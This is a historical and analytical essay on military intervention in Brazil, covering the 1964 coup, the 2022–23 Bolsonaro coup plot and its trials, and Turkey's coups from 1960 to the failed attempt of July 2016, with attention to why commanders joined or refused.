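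On 31 March General Olímpio Mourão Filho marched his troops from Juiz de Fora, in Minas Gerais, towards Rio. The state governor backed him, but the other conspirators were not yet ready. Goulart sent units from Rio to stop Mourão, and some joined him instead. General Amaury Kruel, whose Second Army was based in São Paulo, was an old friend of the president. He telephoned Goulart and asked him to break with the communist-influenced unions. Goulart refused, and Kruel joined the revolt late that night.

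The next day the Fourth Army, in the north-east, arrested the governor of Pernambuco, a Goulart ally. The commander of the First Army in Rio met Kruel and gave up the fight. Goulart flew to Brasília and then to Porto Alegre, where the new commander of the Third Army was willing to resist, but many of his units had already defected. Goulart chose not to fight and went into exile in Uruguay. The presiding officer of Congress had declared the presidency vacant while Goulart was still in Brazil.

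The longer a commander waited, the more he knew about what the others had done, and each defection made it more dangerous to stay loyal to Goulart. Kruel's telephone call suggests that at least one important general was still undecided when the march began. Others had been plotting for months, so the order in which they declared themselves does not prove that each persuaded the next.

The United States favoured the coup, but Stepan rejects both the claim that Washington caused it and the American ambassador's claim that it was "100 per cent" Brazilian. American officials had cut aid to the federal government while helping state governors who opposed Goulart. But Brazilian strategists were writing about internal war in the mid-1950s, before their American counterparts took much interest in it. Only two of the 112 Latin American officers who graduated from the American special warfare school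 at Fort Bragg in 1963 were Brazilian. The officers closest to American cold-war policy had also lost the internal struggles of 1955 and 1961, so their victory in 1964 was not inevitable.

### Why the officers stayed in power

In Stepan's account, interventions before 1964 were short because officers doubted that they were qualified to govern and trusted that a new civilian president could resolve the crisis. Both beliefs had weakened by 1964. The war college had taught officers to plan for national development as well as internal security, which made them more confident that they could govern. Meanwhile, many politicians on the left and right had concluded that the whole system was failing. An intervention is much harder to end when officers distrust all the candidates to replace the president than when everyone agrees on a successor.

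Nine days after the revolt began, the commanders of the three services issued an Institutional Act stating that the revolution "legitimises itself" and did not seek its authority from Congress. In their first lists, they removed 40 legislators from office and suspended the political rights of 100 other people. On 11 April they forced 122 officers into retirement.

In Castro's account, the old pattern seems to have broken more slowly. Castello Branco, now president, intended his exceptional powers to last only months, and let elections for eleven state governors go ahead in October 1965. Opposition candidates won in important states, including Minas Gerais. Three days after the vote, younger officers threatened to revolt at the main barracks in Rio. The war minister, General Artur da Costa e Silva, calmed them by promising no return to the past. The government then issued a second Institutional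 Act, which dissolved the existing parties and made the presidential election indirect.

Castello Branco was president and a general, but he could not assume that troops would obey him. Costa e Silva succeeded him in 1967, although Castello Branco had preferred someone else. Repression was at its worst from 1968 to 1974. General Ernesto Geisel then began a slow liberalisation and brought the hard-line officers under control. His chosen successor handed power to a civilian in 1985.

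Stepan explains well why handing power back was harder in 1964 than in 1945. Castro adds evidence that some officers still wanted to hand it back, and that pressure from their subordinates helped stop them.

### Whether the army was neutral

Brazil's army did not act much like a neutral arbiter. It tended to favour the same side from one crisis to the next, and its members did not broadly agree about the rule they were applying.

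| Crisis | Civilians who wanted the army to act | Who gained | Whether officers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Opponents of Vargas's dictatorship | An interim judge, then an elected general | Mostly |
| 1954 | The UDN and much of the press | Vice-President Café Filho | Mostly, by the end |
| 1955 | The UDN against Kubitschek, his allies for him | Kubitschek | No |
| 1961 | Some conservatives against Goulart, Brizola's movement for him | Goulart, with reduced powers | No |
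| 1964 | Several governors, business groups and most large newspapers | The generals | Enough to win |

In all five crises, the officers who wanted to remove or exclude someone targeted Vargas or his political heirs. The Marxist philosopher João Quartim de Moraes made this central to his attack on Stepan. According to Codato's summary in *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (II)*, Quartim argued that civilian groups allied with particular military factions to defeat adversaries who were nearly always the same. He also denied that civilians freely invited the army to arbitrate, arguing that officers often threatened presidents and parties on their own initiative and the civilians had to accept.

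The charge of coercion is sound for 1954 and 1961, when officers issued demands to a president or Congress, but it fits 1964 less well. In a 1992 interview with Castro's research team, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves complained that civil society had pushed the army into the coup and then disowned it. His complaint is self-serving, but Castro accepts that powerful civilian groups encouraged the coup and worked with the regime.

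Quartim's complaint that Stepan treated the military as a single bloc seems unfair, because political division among officers is the second part of Stepan's pattern, and he describes the officer corps as deeply split in 1955 and 1961. Borges Filho reports a better objection, that this part of the pattern would describe any army since Rome's praetorian guard and so explains little about Brazil.

Quartim also questioned the election figures that Stepan used as evidence that officers intervene when civilians are divided. Winners took about 57 per cent of the vote in the three presidential elections with military involvement (1910, 1922 and 1930) and an average of 91.6 per cent in the elections without it. State political bosses controlled much of the voting in that period, so the larger figure may fairly reflect agreement among them, but it is a poor measure of public opinion. Three elections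 are also too few to support a general rule.

Borges Filho also discusses critics who look for causes inside the army. José Murilo de Carvalho argued that before 1930 officers destabilised politics because they resented their subordinate place in the state. Antônio Carlos Peixoto described a triangle of civilian groups, military factions and the high command, in which civilians appeal to the whole army but a faction usually takes the appeal to the high command. Peixoto's account fits the three episodes best, since it can explain how Denys protected an inauguration in 1955 and vetoed one in 1961.

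Stepan describes politicians as most willing to approve an intervention when newly mobilised groups threatened to enter politics. His pattern holds even if the army was not impartial, because he was describing a practice that elites accepted. The term "moderating" makes that practice sound more even-handed than it was.

### What the episodes can establish

Case histories are good for establishing the order of events. Lott's troops moved before Congress voted, and Kruel telephoned Goulart before joining the revolt. Case histories can also establish motive, but this is harder, because a general who changed sides in 1964 had good reason to remember acting on principle. Castro's project recorded 200 hours of interviews with officers, and he treats them as competing retrospective interpretations.

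We cannot tell from these cases how often refusal works. Historians study 1961 because Machado Lopes's defiance changed the outcome, and they have little reason to study a captain who refused an order and was replaced within the hour. Estimating a success rate would require a list of every time soldiers received such an order, including the times they obeyed, and nobody has compiled one for Brazil.

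## Testimony and trial records from Brazil's crisis of 2022–23

The crisis after Brazil's election of October 2022 left a far fuller record than the crises of 1955 and 1961. Police found drafts, notes and phone messages, and the Supreme Court heard two of the three service commanders as witnesses and tried the third as a defendant. The prosecutor-general's office, the PGR, summarised its accusations in a speech at the trial. The speech presents only the prosecution's case, but the defence disputed what the events meant more than whether they took place.

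### Between the vote and the handover

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat President Jair Bolsonaro in the run-off of 30 October 2022. Bolsonaro's term ran until the end of the year, so he was still the undisputed lawful commander of the armed forces, and the danger was a self-coup.

Jair Bolsonaro had been attacking the voting machines since at least mid-2021. At a July 2022 cabinet meeting attended by the service commanders, he claimed that the results were already inside the computers and told his ministers to repeat his claims. After his defeat, allies obtained a report according to which he would have won if only votes from machines built in 2020 were counted. The electoral court dismissed it, and according to the prosecutor general's office (PGR), the report's technical author had never claimed that the other machines were unfit.

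Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases, most visibly at army headquarters in Brasília, and called for "military intervention". General Mário Fernandes, a senior official in the presidency, visited the Brasília camp on four days in November. On 11 November a special forces officer asked Lieutenant Colonel Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, whether the protesters should go to Congress and the Supreme Court, and whether the armed forces would guarantee that they could stay there. Cid answered yes to both.

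Cid, who became a cooperating witness, testified that Bolsonaro kept people hoping that something would happen to convince the armed forces, and that this was one reason Bolsonaro did not send the campers home. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, the army commander, told the Court that Bolsonaro never asked him to keep the campers there. Both statements can be true, because Bolsonaro could let the camp stay without asking the army to do anything.

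A smaller group planned to murder Lula, his vice-president-elect and Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who headed the electoral court. On 12 November officers met at the home of General Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, to discuss the plan, which they called *Punhal Verde Amarelo* (green and yellow dagger). Fernandes admitted writing it but called it an exercise of imagination. The PGR replied that the group had moved men and weapons to Brasília, got physically close to Moraes, and stopped only because the decree they were waiting for never came.

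### The drafts

The decree went through several versions. The first would have ordered the arrest of two Supreme Court justices and the president of the Senate, while a later one would have ordered only Moraes's arrest. Cid testified that Bolsonaro read the text and asked for that change, Correio Braziliense (2025) reported. The decree opened with about ten pages of "whereas" clauses on supposed interference by the courts.

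Police found another version at the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's justice minister. It declared a state of defence, an emergency regime, within the electoral court and created a "Commission of Electoral Regularity" to examine the result. Police also found an outline called "Operation 142", after the disputed article of the constitution, on the desk of an aide to Braga Netto at the headquarters of Bolsonaro's party. The outline proposed annulling the elections, extending existing terms of office and replacing the whole electoral court. Its last line was "Lula does not go up the ramp", meaning the ramp of the presidential palace.

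According to the PGR's summary of the commanders' account, Bolsonaro's side would sign the measures once the armed forces had agreed to support them. The rest of the plan therefore depended on the meetings with the commanders.

### The meetings of December 2022

On 7 December Bolsonaro called the commanders to his residence, the Alvorada palace, where an aide read out some of the "whereas" clauses. Freire Gomes testified that the president presented the material only for their information, told them a study was under way and did not ask for their opinion. Itabira Online's summary of the charges places all three commanders at the meeting, but Freire Gomes testified that Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior of the air force was absent.

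More meetings followed in the next week, with more detailed and concrete measures. On 14 December the defence minister, General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, called the commanders to his ministry and brought his own draft. Jornal do Tocantins quotes Baptista Junior's police statement that he understood the document to be an order preventing the new government from taking office. He told the minister that he would not even accept a copy and that the air force would not allow a coup, and he left before the meeting ended.

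According to the extracts in Preto no Branco, he had already told Bolsonaro in person that Bolsonaro could not remain in power after his term. He also told police that Freire Gomes had discouraged the president from using emergency powers or a law-and-order operation to stay in power.

Braga Netto then directed a campaign against the two reluctant commanders, according to the PGR. They faced online attacks, and a group of officers published an open letter urging insurrection.

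### Where the accounts differ

Moraes, who also oversaw the criminal case, released the commanders' police statements in March 2024. According to a comparison by Brasil de Fato (2024), both men said that Bolsonaro had shown them drafts more than once, that they had rejected the drafts, and that the navy commander had signalled support. They differed on whether Freire Gomes had threatened to arrest the president. In May 2025 both testified in court, and on 24 June Moraes brought Freire Gomes face to face with Torres. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Termo de Assentada* (2025), the record of that hearing, sets some of the earlier statements side by side.

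| Point | Statements to police | Statements to the Court |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of arrest | Baptista Junior: Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him | Freire Gomes: he gave no such order, but warned that the president could go to prison |
| Draft from Torres's home | Freire Gomes: he had heard its content in the meetings | Freire Gomes: the content was similar, but he never called it the same document |
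| Torres's part | Freire Gomes: Torres explained the legal basis for possible measures | Freire Gomes: Torres gave legal advice once or twice and never urged anything illegal. Torres: he never attended such a meeting |
| Meeting of 14 December | Freire Gomes: the minister's draft was broader than the president's | Freire Gomes: the meeting ended before anyone read out a document |

Correio Braziliense (2025) reported in May that Freire Gomes had withdrawn his earlier claim to have threatened an arrest. Moraes rebuked him in court, telling him that a witness who had lied to the police had to admit it. But the 2024 reports indicate that the account of the threat came from Baptista Junior's statement, so on this point Freire Gomes was contradicting his colleague more than himself.

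In the first version, the general claims power over the president by announcing that he will arrest him, and he has the troops to do it, while in the second he gives a superior legal advice by warning that a decree could lead to prison. Freire Gomes has reason to prefer the second version, which keeps him within the chain of command. By his account, he explained that there was no sign of electoral fraud, told Bolsonaro to think about "the day after", and warned that one exceptional measure would lead to others. He said that Bolsonaro agreed and did not raise the matter again. The record gives no date for this conversation, so it is unclear how it fits with the defence minister's draft of 14 December.

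Freire Gomes's softened account of Torres matters more for Torres's guilt than for the wider story. At the June hearing Freire Gomes placed the meetings they both attended before 7 December, some perhaps before the election, and said they had discussed a law-and-order operation because of instability in the country. The accounts of 14 December are harder to reconcile. The defence minister might have described a text that nobody read aloud, but then Freire Gomes could hardly have compared it in detail with the earlier one.

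### The navy commander

The case against Admiral Almir Garnier, the navy commander, relied heavily on statements to police by the other two service commanders. Both said that he had put his troops at Bolsonaro's disposal, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024). The Prosecutor General's Office (PGR) alleged that he agreed promptly and offered to supply forces.

Garnier's lawyer asked why prosecutors had charged his client and not the other two commanders, who had attended the same kind of meeting. The obvious answer is that they refused, but the question has some force because neither resigned in protest or, so far as their statements show, reported the president while he was in office. The evidence that Garnier voiced support is stronger than any evidence of what the navy would have done. He could have made the offer without committing himself to much if he expected the army to decide the matter,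 and his sailors and marines might also have refused.

### The attack of 8 January

Freire Gomes left his post on 30 December, and Lula took office two days later. On 8 January 2023 a crowd of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In December there had also been an attack on the Federal Police building in Brasília and a failed plan to blow up a fuel truck near the city's airport.

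In the PGR's account, the plotters had failed to persuade the army and air force commanders and now hoped that disorder would force the army to intervene. The attack may not have been their main aim, but they came to want it once it was the only option left. Prosecutors cited rioters' use of security barriers as ladders and fire hoses against tear gas as evidence of training. Cid had also reported that special forces soldiers were mixing with the campers.

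This part of the case relies more on inference than the part about the meetings. Some of the rioters were skilled, but that does not show who sent them. Cid's message about going to Congress and the Court is better evidence, although it was two months old by the day of the riot. Torres, by then security secretary of the Federal District, was abroad that day. He told the Court that no intelligence report had warned of an attack and that his deputy was in charge. In a separate case, prosecutors also charged commanders of the district's police with criminal omission. Supremo Tribunal Federal (2025) records Moraes's vote in that case.

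### The defendants' version

Bolsonaro's main defence was that nothing had been put into effect. He pointed out that a president must convene advisory councils before declaring an emergency, and told reporters in March 2025 that he had not convened them, signed any decree or taken any preparatory steps. His lawyers argued that the full Supreme Court, rather than a panel of five, should try a former president. In their filing (Bolsonaro's defence, 2025), they also objected that they had received only the extracts of seized material that police and prosecutors had selected.

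Torres called the paper found at his house "the Google draft" because anyone could find it online. He claimed that it had arrived at his ministry in an envelope, that he had taken it home in a folder of routine papers and that it was due to be thrown away. He also said it was so badly written that it had the wrong name for the court.

Defence lawyers also argued that a president cannot logically overthrow his own government. The PGR replied that the law against coups protects the lawful way of holding power, not the person who holds it, so it covers self-coups. This seems right, since otherwise a president could use the army to cancel an election without breaking that law.

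The point about the councils is more serious, because it concerns where preparation ends and an attempt begins. Bolsonaro still had some formal steps to complete before issuing a decree. He could have completed them quickly and without much help, but he could not have enforced a decree without soldiers. If he asked the commanders for their support, he had begun on the hardest part. If he only informed them of a study, as Freire Gomes told the Court he did on 7 December, the defence has a better case for that meeting, though not obviously for the later ones.

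### The judgment of September 2025

Police had accused 37 people in November 2024, and prosecutors charged 34 of them in February 2025, according to O Jacaré (2025). The Court's First Panel tried eight together as the "crucial nucleus": Bolsonaro; Braga Netto; Torres; Garnier; Nogueira; Cid; General Augusto Heleno, the president's former security minister; and Alexandre Ramagem, former head of the intelligence agency.

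On 11 September the panel convicted them by four votes to one. Moraes, Flávio Dino, Cármen Lúcia and Cristiano Zanin formed the majority. No Brazilian court had ever sentenced a former president to prison for crimes against the constitutional order, as Correio Braziliense (2025) noted. Bolsonaro received 27 years and three months, which GZH's *Saiba como fica a situação de Jair Bolsonaro* (2026) breaks down as follows:

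- attempted coup, eight years and two months;
- criminal organisation, seven years and seven months;
- attempted violent abolition of the democratic state, six years and six months;
- aggravated damage to property, two years and six months;
- damage to protected heritage, two years and six months.

Garnier and Torres each received 24 years.

Justice Luiz Fux, in a dissent that lasted about ten hours, voted to acquit Bolsonaro on every count and to convict only Cid and Braga Netto, each of a single crime. He had written the 2024 opinion that denied the army any moderating power, so his dissent did not endorse the claim that it has one. MercoPress (2025) reports his view that courts cannot "punish private drafts" and that Garnier's presence at meetings was not enough to convict him, because Garnier had carried out no part of a plan.

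Fux's argument is strongest for papers that stayed in a notebook or a folder. It is weaker for a draft that the president and his defence minister presented to military commanders. Critics of the trial also object to Moraes's role, since he was both an intended victim of the plot and the judge in charge of the case. Three other justices reached the same verdict, but the evidence before them came from an inquiry he had directed.

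### Appeals, shorter sentences and military rank

Bolsonaro's lawyers challenged the judgment in October 2025. Brazilian law allows a further appeal against a divided verdict, but in November Moraes ruled it out because only one justice had voted to acquit (Moraes 2025). The convictions became final that month. In December the panel convicted Fernandes and four of the other five defendants in a second group, according to Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025).

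Congress meanwhile voted to shorten the sentences. In December 2025 the Chamber passed the bill by 291 to 148 and the Senate by 48 to 25. Lula vetoed all of it, Congress overrode the veto on 30 April 2026, and the bill became law on 8 May. Moraes suspended it the next day. Último Segundo's *STF começa a julgar Lei da Dosimetria; entenda o impacto* (2026) explains that the law stops judges from adding together the penalties for a coup and for violent abolition when both arise from the same events. It also lets many prisoners leave the strictest regime after a sixth of their term, and cuts sentences by one third to two thirds for people who acted as part of a crowd, unless they led or financed it.

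Estimates of Bolsonaro's new term differ, partly because the judge may increase the heavier penalty when dropping the lighter one. His lawyers calculate 19 years and seven months, GZH gets 20 years and nine months by subtraction, and a more cautious projection is about 22 years. He would not qualify for the reduction for crimes committed in a crowd, because the Court found that he led the plot.

The Supreme Court began voting online on the law's validity on 4 December 2026, with a deadline of 15 December. According to Último Segundo's *STF julga dosimetria em dezembro; veja quem será beneficiado* (2026), the Court counted 455 convicts who might benefit and 200 people still in custody, some under house arrest. Bolsonaro, who had been under house arrest, was in hospital with bronchopneumonia when the vote opened.

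Congress has not passed a general amnesty, but Veja's *STF começa a julgar esta semana lei que pode reduzir a pena* reports that the right-wing majority due to enter the Senate in February 2027 favours one and campaigned on impeaching Supreme Court justices. An officer considering a coup will care how long coup leaders actually stay in prison, as well as how long their sentences are, so the sentences may deter future plotters less than they first appeared to.

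The Superior Military Court has not yet decided whether the officers keep their ranks. On 3 February 2026 military prosecutors asked it to expel Bolsonaro, a retired army captain, along with Heleno, Nogueira, Braga Netto and Garnier. Ten of the court's fifteen judges are officers, and a tie favours the defendant. The court is not supposed to reconsider guilt. It has ordered 84 expulsions in 97 cases since 2018, according to Brasil 247's *Ministério Público Militar pede perda de patentes de Bolsonaro e generais*.

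Those cases did not involve former ministers and service chiefs. Some of the military court's judges may re-examine the evidence to save the ranks of Heleno and Nogueira, according to Bahia Notícias' *Ala de tribunal militar deve rever provas do STF para manter patente*. In June the court unanimously rejected Bolsonaro's attempt to remove one judge from his case. In November Sputnik Brasil's *STM deve adiar para 2027 julgamento sobre patente de Bolsonaro* (2026) cited press reports that the ruling on his rank would probably be delayed until 2027.

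### Why the two commanders refused

The PGR attributed the refusals to loyalty to the constitution. Baptista Junior's conduct fits this explanation well, because someone considering only the plan's chances of success would have had little reason to refuse even a copy of the document. Freire Gomes also gave a legal reason, the absence of fraud. But prosecutors needed both men as credible witnesses, so they had an interest in presenting them as loyal to the constitution.

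A second explanation is that Freire Gomes could not have persuaded the army to follow him. MPF's *Sustentação oral*, the prosecution's speech in the case against a third group of defendants, cites a recording in which a plotter complains that generals had withdrawn their support. The PGR alleged that the plotters were counting on the head of the land operations command to lead the troops instead, but the Court later acquitted him. So there is little firm evidence that any general with troops was ready to replace Freire Gomes, and he may have known this.

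Fear of failure is hard to separate from the belief that the decree was illegal, because an officer can have both. Freire Gomes's warning about "the day after" was about consequences, much like Castello Branco's argument in 1955 that a regime installed by force would have to survive by force.

Foreign pressure is a possible explanation but has the least support in the testimony. The United States recognised Lula's victory on election night, and officers could foresee isolation after a coup, but neither commander gave this as a reason in his reported statements.

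All three commanders were under the same constitution and could expect the same foreign reaction, so if Garnier did offer troops, neither factor was enough to determine a commander's answer. Personal conviction could explain the difference, and so could the services' different positions, since the army would have had to do most of the work and take most of the blame. Freire Gomes most likely refused both because he believed the decree had no legal basis and because he doubted that the army would follow him. The evidence does not show which reason would have prevailed if the generals below him had been eager.

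### How declining to arbitrate settled the matter

Neither commander claimed a right to choose the president. Strictly speaking, neither disobeyed an order, because Bolsonaro wanted their agreement before he signed anything. Yet the police concluded that the coup failed for reasons outside Bolsonaro's control, and the PGR said it failed because the army and air force did not support it.

Who benefits when soldiers do nothing depends on the circumstances. If a defeated president has barricaded himself in the palace, troops who stay in barracks help him. In Brazil in December 2022 they helped the winner, Lula, because Bolsonaro's term would end on a fixed date and the electoral court and Congress were ready to carry on with the handover. Bolsonaro needed soldiers to stop the handover, which could go ahead without them. The commanders could therefore leave the decision with the voters by withholding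 their help.

Their refusal still depended on the fact that a president needs other people to use force for him, which is also what makes the idea of a moderating power attractive to officers. If both men had agreed, judges could have done little. The PGR conceded in its opening that the legal order has no remedy once an armed usurpation has succeeded in destroying it.

### What interested witnesses can prove

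Everyone who described the meetings had a personal stake in their account. The two commanders risked charges if they seemed willing, and questions about why they kept attending if they seemed passive. Cid hoped for a lighter sentence. Torres and Bolsonaro were defendants, and Moraes reminded the June hearing that defendants have no duty to tell the truth under Brazilian law.

Such testimony is most reliable where records from the time support it. Palace entry logs, messages about the meetings and photographs of a draft on Cid's devices make it very hard to doubt that the meetings took place and were about how to stop the handover. The commanders' agreement about Garnier is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be, because both men looked better in comparison with a colleague who had said yes.

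Testimony cannot establish the exact words of an unrecorded conversation, and it is even weaker evidence of motive. Freire Gomes may sincerely remember acting out of legal conviction because that is how the story turned out. No witness can establish what he would have done if Bolsonaro had signed the decree and sent it to him as an order.

### The decisions on which the outcome turned

Some of these rest on the accounts of people with an interest in them, but each was a choice that someone could have made differently:

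- Bolsonaro sought the commanders' support before signing a decree, and did not sign one when two of them withheld it.
- Freire Gomes refused to support the measures, warned the president of the consequences and stayed in command until 30 December, which kept the post out of more willing hands.
- Baptista Junior told Bolsonaro that he could not stay in office, and later refused to take the defence minister's draft.
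- Garnier, by his colleagues' account, offered troops, but he did not send any on his own.
- Nogueira took a draft to the commanders when he could have declined to.
- Generals below Freire Gomes did not move without him, and some withdrew support that the plotters had counted on.
- The men tracking Moraes waited for a decree and stopped when none came.
- Army officers let the camps stand outside their bases for weeks.
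- On 8 January no commander brought his troops out on the side of the crowd.

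## The historical record in Turkey from 1960 to the present

Turkish officers claimed to be protecting Kemalism, whereas Brazilian officers who removed presidents usually claimed to be settling quarrels among politicians. Kemalism was the official ideology of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, himself a general, founded in 1923. *The Cambridge History of Turkey* (2008) names secularism and territorial unity as the ideology's fundamental components. A government could therefore offend the army by giving religion a larger place in public life or making concessions to the Kurdish minority.

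### The doctrine and the officers who learned it

Atatürk gave his officers mixed instructions about politics. A law of December 1923 required them to resign from the army before entering parliament, and a year later the chief of the General Staff lost his seat in the cabinet. But in a speech at Konya in 1931, Atatürk said that the nation considered its army "the guardian of its ideals". Sarigil (2012), in *The Turkish Military*, calls this guardianship symbolic until 1960, because the generals mostly agreed with the politicians they served and so had little reason to intervene.

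Officers learned the doctrine at military schools, which many of them entered as teenagers. The army's Supreme Military Council expelled officers who did not fit, and until 2010 they could not appeal to a court.

This training gave officers a common vocabulary, but their politics still differed. Esen (2020), in *Praetorian Army in Action*, shows that some officers of the 1960s were anti-communists who favoured NATO, while others resented American influence and wanted the state to run the economy. Both groups were loyal to Kemalism as they understood it, so the doctrine was little help to a colonel who had to choose between two generals.

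### The National Security Council

The army exercised its routine influence through the National Security Council (NSC), where commanders and ministers discussed state affairs. The 1961 constitution created the council after the first coup. Scholars usually describe it as a means of controlling civilians. Esen adds that its designers also wanted to calm junior officers, who might plot less if they knew their generals had a say in government.

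The National Security Council grew stronger after later interventions. At first it only supplied information to the government. From 1971 it made recommendations, and under the 1982 constitution the government had to give them priority. The council now consisted of five commanders, four ministers and the president. Until 1989 the president was General Kenan Evren, who had led the 1980 coup. A general also ran its secretariat.

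According to Sarigil, the council made decisions on banks, privatisation and foreign policy as well as defence. The General Staff drafted the national security policy document, known as the Red Book, which the council's civilian members could read but not revise. The military also had representatives on the bodies that supervised universities and broadcasting. Because the generals could press their views on ministers every month, they seldom needed to threaten a coup.

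### Who inside the army decided

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | Junior and middle-ranking officers, with a general as figurehead | They took power |
| February 1962 and May 1963 | Colonel Talat Aydemir and his followers, against the high command | Both revolts failed |
| March 1971 | The chief of the General Staff and the three service commanders | The prime minister resigned |
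| September 1980 | The same four posts and the gendarmerie commander | They took power |
| February 1997 | The generals on the NSC | The prime minister resigned months later |
| April 2007 | The General Staff, in an online statement | The government won an election |
| July 2016 | A faction, against most senior commanders | The coup failed |

By 1960 Prime Minister Adnan Menderes had won over the top generals with promotions and seats in parliament, which angered the officers below them. His government censored opposition newspapers, and that April his party set up a parliamentary committee to investigate the opposition. Plotters in the army's personnel department had already posted their friends to the Presidential Guard and other key units. On 27 May they seized Ankara and Istanbul with the regiments they controlled and arrested the chief of the General Staff within hours.

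General Ragıp Gümüşpala, who commanded the Third Army in the east, refused to join until he heard that General Cemal Gürsel, commander of the land forces, was leading the coup. In fact Gürsel had given the plotters only tacit support. They had picked him because other generals would obey him.

The junta soon split between officers who wanted to rule for years and those who wanted an early handover. In November Gürsel expelled 14 hardliners and sent them to embassies abroad. The junta had also forced about 5,000 officers into retirement, and a secret group formed among those who remained. In June 1961 this group made Gürsel reinstate an air force commander he had just removed. Esen concludes that the army gave up power that year because it was divided, and that democratic conviction had little to do with it.

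Colonel Aydemir, who commanded the military academy in Ankara, opposed the return of civilian rule. In February 1962 he reportedly told the new chief of the General Staff, Cevdet Sunay, that the loyal generals did not control their own units. The government forced him to retire on 22 February, and he revolted the same day with his cadets and some of the capital's regiments, including the Presidential Guard. They surrounded parliament and the presidential palace but took neither. Prime Minister İsmet İnönü refused to negotiate, Sunay condemned the revolt on the radio, and sympathetic officers in Istanbul did not join. Aydemir surrendered when his only alternative was to attack other army units.

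Talat Aydemir attempted a second coup in May 1963, with fewer troops. When officers heard his name in the broadcast announcing the coup, they knew it lacked broad support, and many refused to join. The state executed him in 1964.

By 1971 the generals disliked the government and also feared their own junior officers. Left-wing officers had planned a coup with the apparent approval of the land and air force commanders, who backed out at a meeting on 9 March. Three days later the chief of the General Staff and the service commanders broadcast a memorandum demanding a new government. Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned the same day, although his party had a majority in parliament.

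Parliament stayed open, but the generals chose the next prime minister and purged the left-wing officers. The new government declared martial law in eleven provinces and suppressed unions and left-wing groups. Those it arrested included two law professors who had helped design the 1961 constitution.

In 1980 the high command acted together from the start. Evren and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie (a military police force) sent orders down the chain of command, so a lieutenant who occupied a ministry was obeying his superiors. They closed parliament, banned leading politicians and ruled until 1983. Sarigil calls the coup the bloodiest intervention in the republic's history.

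At the National Security Council meeting of 28 February 1997, the generals pressed a list of measures against political Islam on Necmettin Erbakan, who led Turkey's first pro-Islamist government. He resigned in June, so the generals did not need to take over.

Ten years later, military pressure failed. The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had Islamist roots, nominated Abdullah Gül for president. On 27 April 2007 the General Staff posted a statement calling the armed forces "an absolute defender of secularism" and promising action when necessary. The government called an early election and won it with almost 47 per cent of the vote. Parliament then elected Gül, and the generals backed down.

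When the top commanders acted together in 1971, 1980 and 1997, the forces followed them and the commanders got what they wanted. Of the four revolts that began outside the high command, only the one in 1960 succeeded, and its leaders had to recruit a general to head it. In 2007 the commanders could probably still have moved troops, but against a government that voters had just re-elected.

### How the generals lost the role

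The European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate in December 1999 and required it to put the army under civilian control. Generals found this hard to oppose, because joining the West had long been part of the Kemalist programme. In 2001 parliament made the NSC's decisions advisory and gave four more ministers seats on it. In 2003 it removed the secretary-general's executive powers and opened the post to civilians. In 2010 civilian courts gained the power to try officers for crimes against the constitutional order, and the government annulled a secret 1997 protocol that had let the army operate in cities without a civilian request. Parliament rewrote Article 35 in 2013.

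General Hilmi Özkök, chief of the General Staff from 2002 to 2006, accepted the change. He pointed out that politicians banned by earlier juntas had returned as prime ministers and presidents, and concluded that the interventions had failed. Some of his successors disagreed. In a recording leaked in 2011, General Işık Koşaner said it did not matter whether politicians kept Article 35, because guarding the republic was the army's "natural and historical duty".

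Prosecutors had meanwhile detained hundreds of serving and retired officers on charges of plotting coups, in cases known as Ergenekon and Sledgehammer. The last two generals to run the NSC's secretariat received sentences of 13 and 18 years. In 1971 and 1980 the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy and air force had brought down governments. In 2011 the holders of those four posts, led by Koşaner, resigned together after failing to win promotions for officers under arrest.

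By mid-2016 courts had overturned the proceedings, whose core evidence was fabricated, according to Carnegie Endowment (2016). Suspicion fell on the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher living in the United States, whose movement had members in the police, the courts and the army and had been allied with the AKP. Esen writes that officers with alleged ties to Gülen reached the army's upper ranks under the AKP, and that the government used them against its opponents in those ranks. If he is right, the methods that broke the old guardians' power also helped promote some of the officers behind the next coup attempt.

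### The night of 15 July 2016

Hours before the coup attempt, an army aviation major warned the intelligence service that officers planned to seize its chief, according to the official account in Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye to mark 10 years since FETO's failed coup attempt* (2026). General Hulusi Akar, the chief of the General Staff, closed the airspace and ordered military aircraft back to their bases. The plotters realised they had been exposed and moved the start from 3 a.m. to 8.30 p.m., when most people were still awake.

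*Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella, 2016) reports that land forces and gendarmerie units seized Istanbul's main airport, the bridges over the Bosphorus and the General Staff headquarters in Ankara. Air force jets attacked the intelligence headquarters and the presidential palace. The plotters bombed parliament twice and struck a police special operations base outside the capital.

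The General Staff later counted 8,651 participants in the coup attempt, or 1.5 per cent of the armed forces, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt*. A third of them, 2,890, were privates or military students. The participants used 74 tanks, 24 fighter jets, 37 helicopters and three ships.

Most senior commanders refused to take part. The plotters tried to persuade Akar, then to force him, and held him hostage when he still resisted, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed*. *Turkey's Failed Coup* explains that, with him and other commanders captive, they used the General Staff to send instructions to every army unit as if the whole command supported the coup. An officer at a distant base could not tell from the message alone who had sent it. Unlike the plotters of 1960, who had a general willing to lend his name,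 those of 2016 had only captured the headquarters that issued the generals' orders.

General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, warned President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about the plot and became acting chief while Akar was a prisoner. On the morning of 16 July, according to Yeni Şafak, he announced that the chain of command had rejected the coup from the start. His announcement gave officers a public alternative to the orders from headquarters.

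Brigadier General Semih Terzi arrived at the special forces headquarters to take it over for the plotters. Staff Sergeant Ömer Halisdemir had to choose between obeying him and obeying the lawful commander, Lieutenant General Zekai Aksakallı. Acting on Aksakallı's orders, Halisdemir shot Terzi, and Terzi's soldiers immediately killed Halisdemir.

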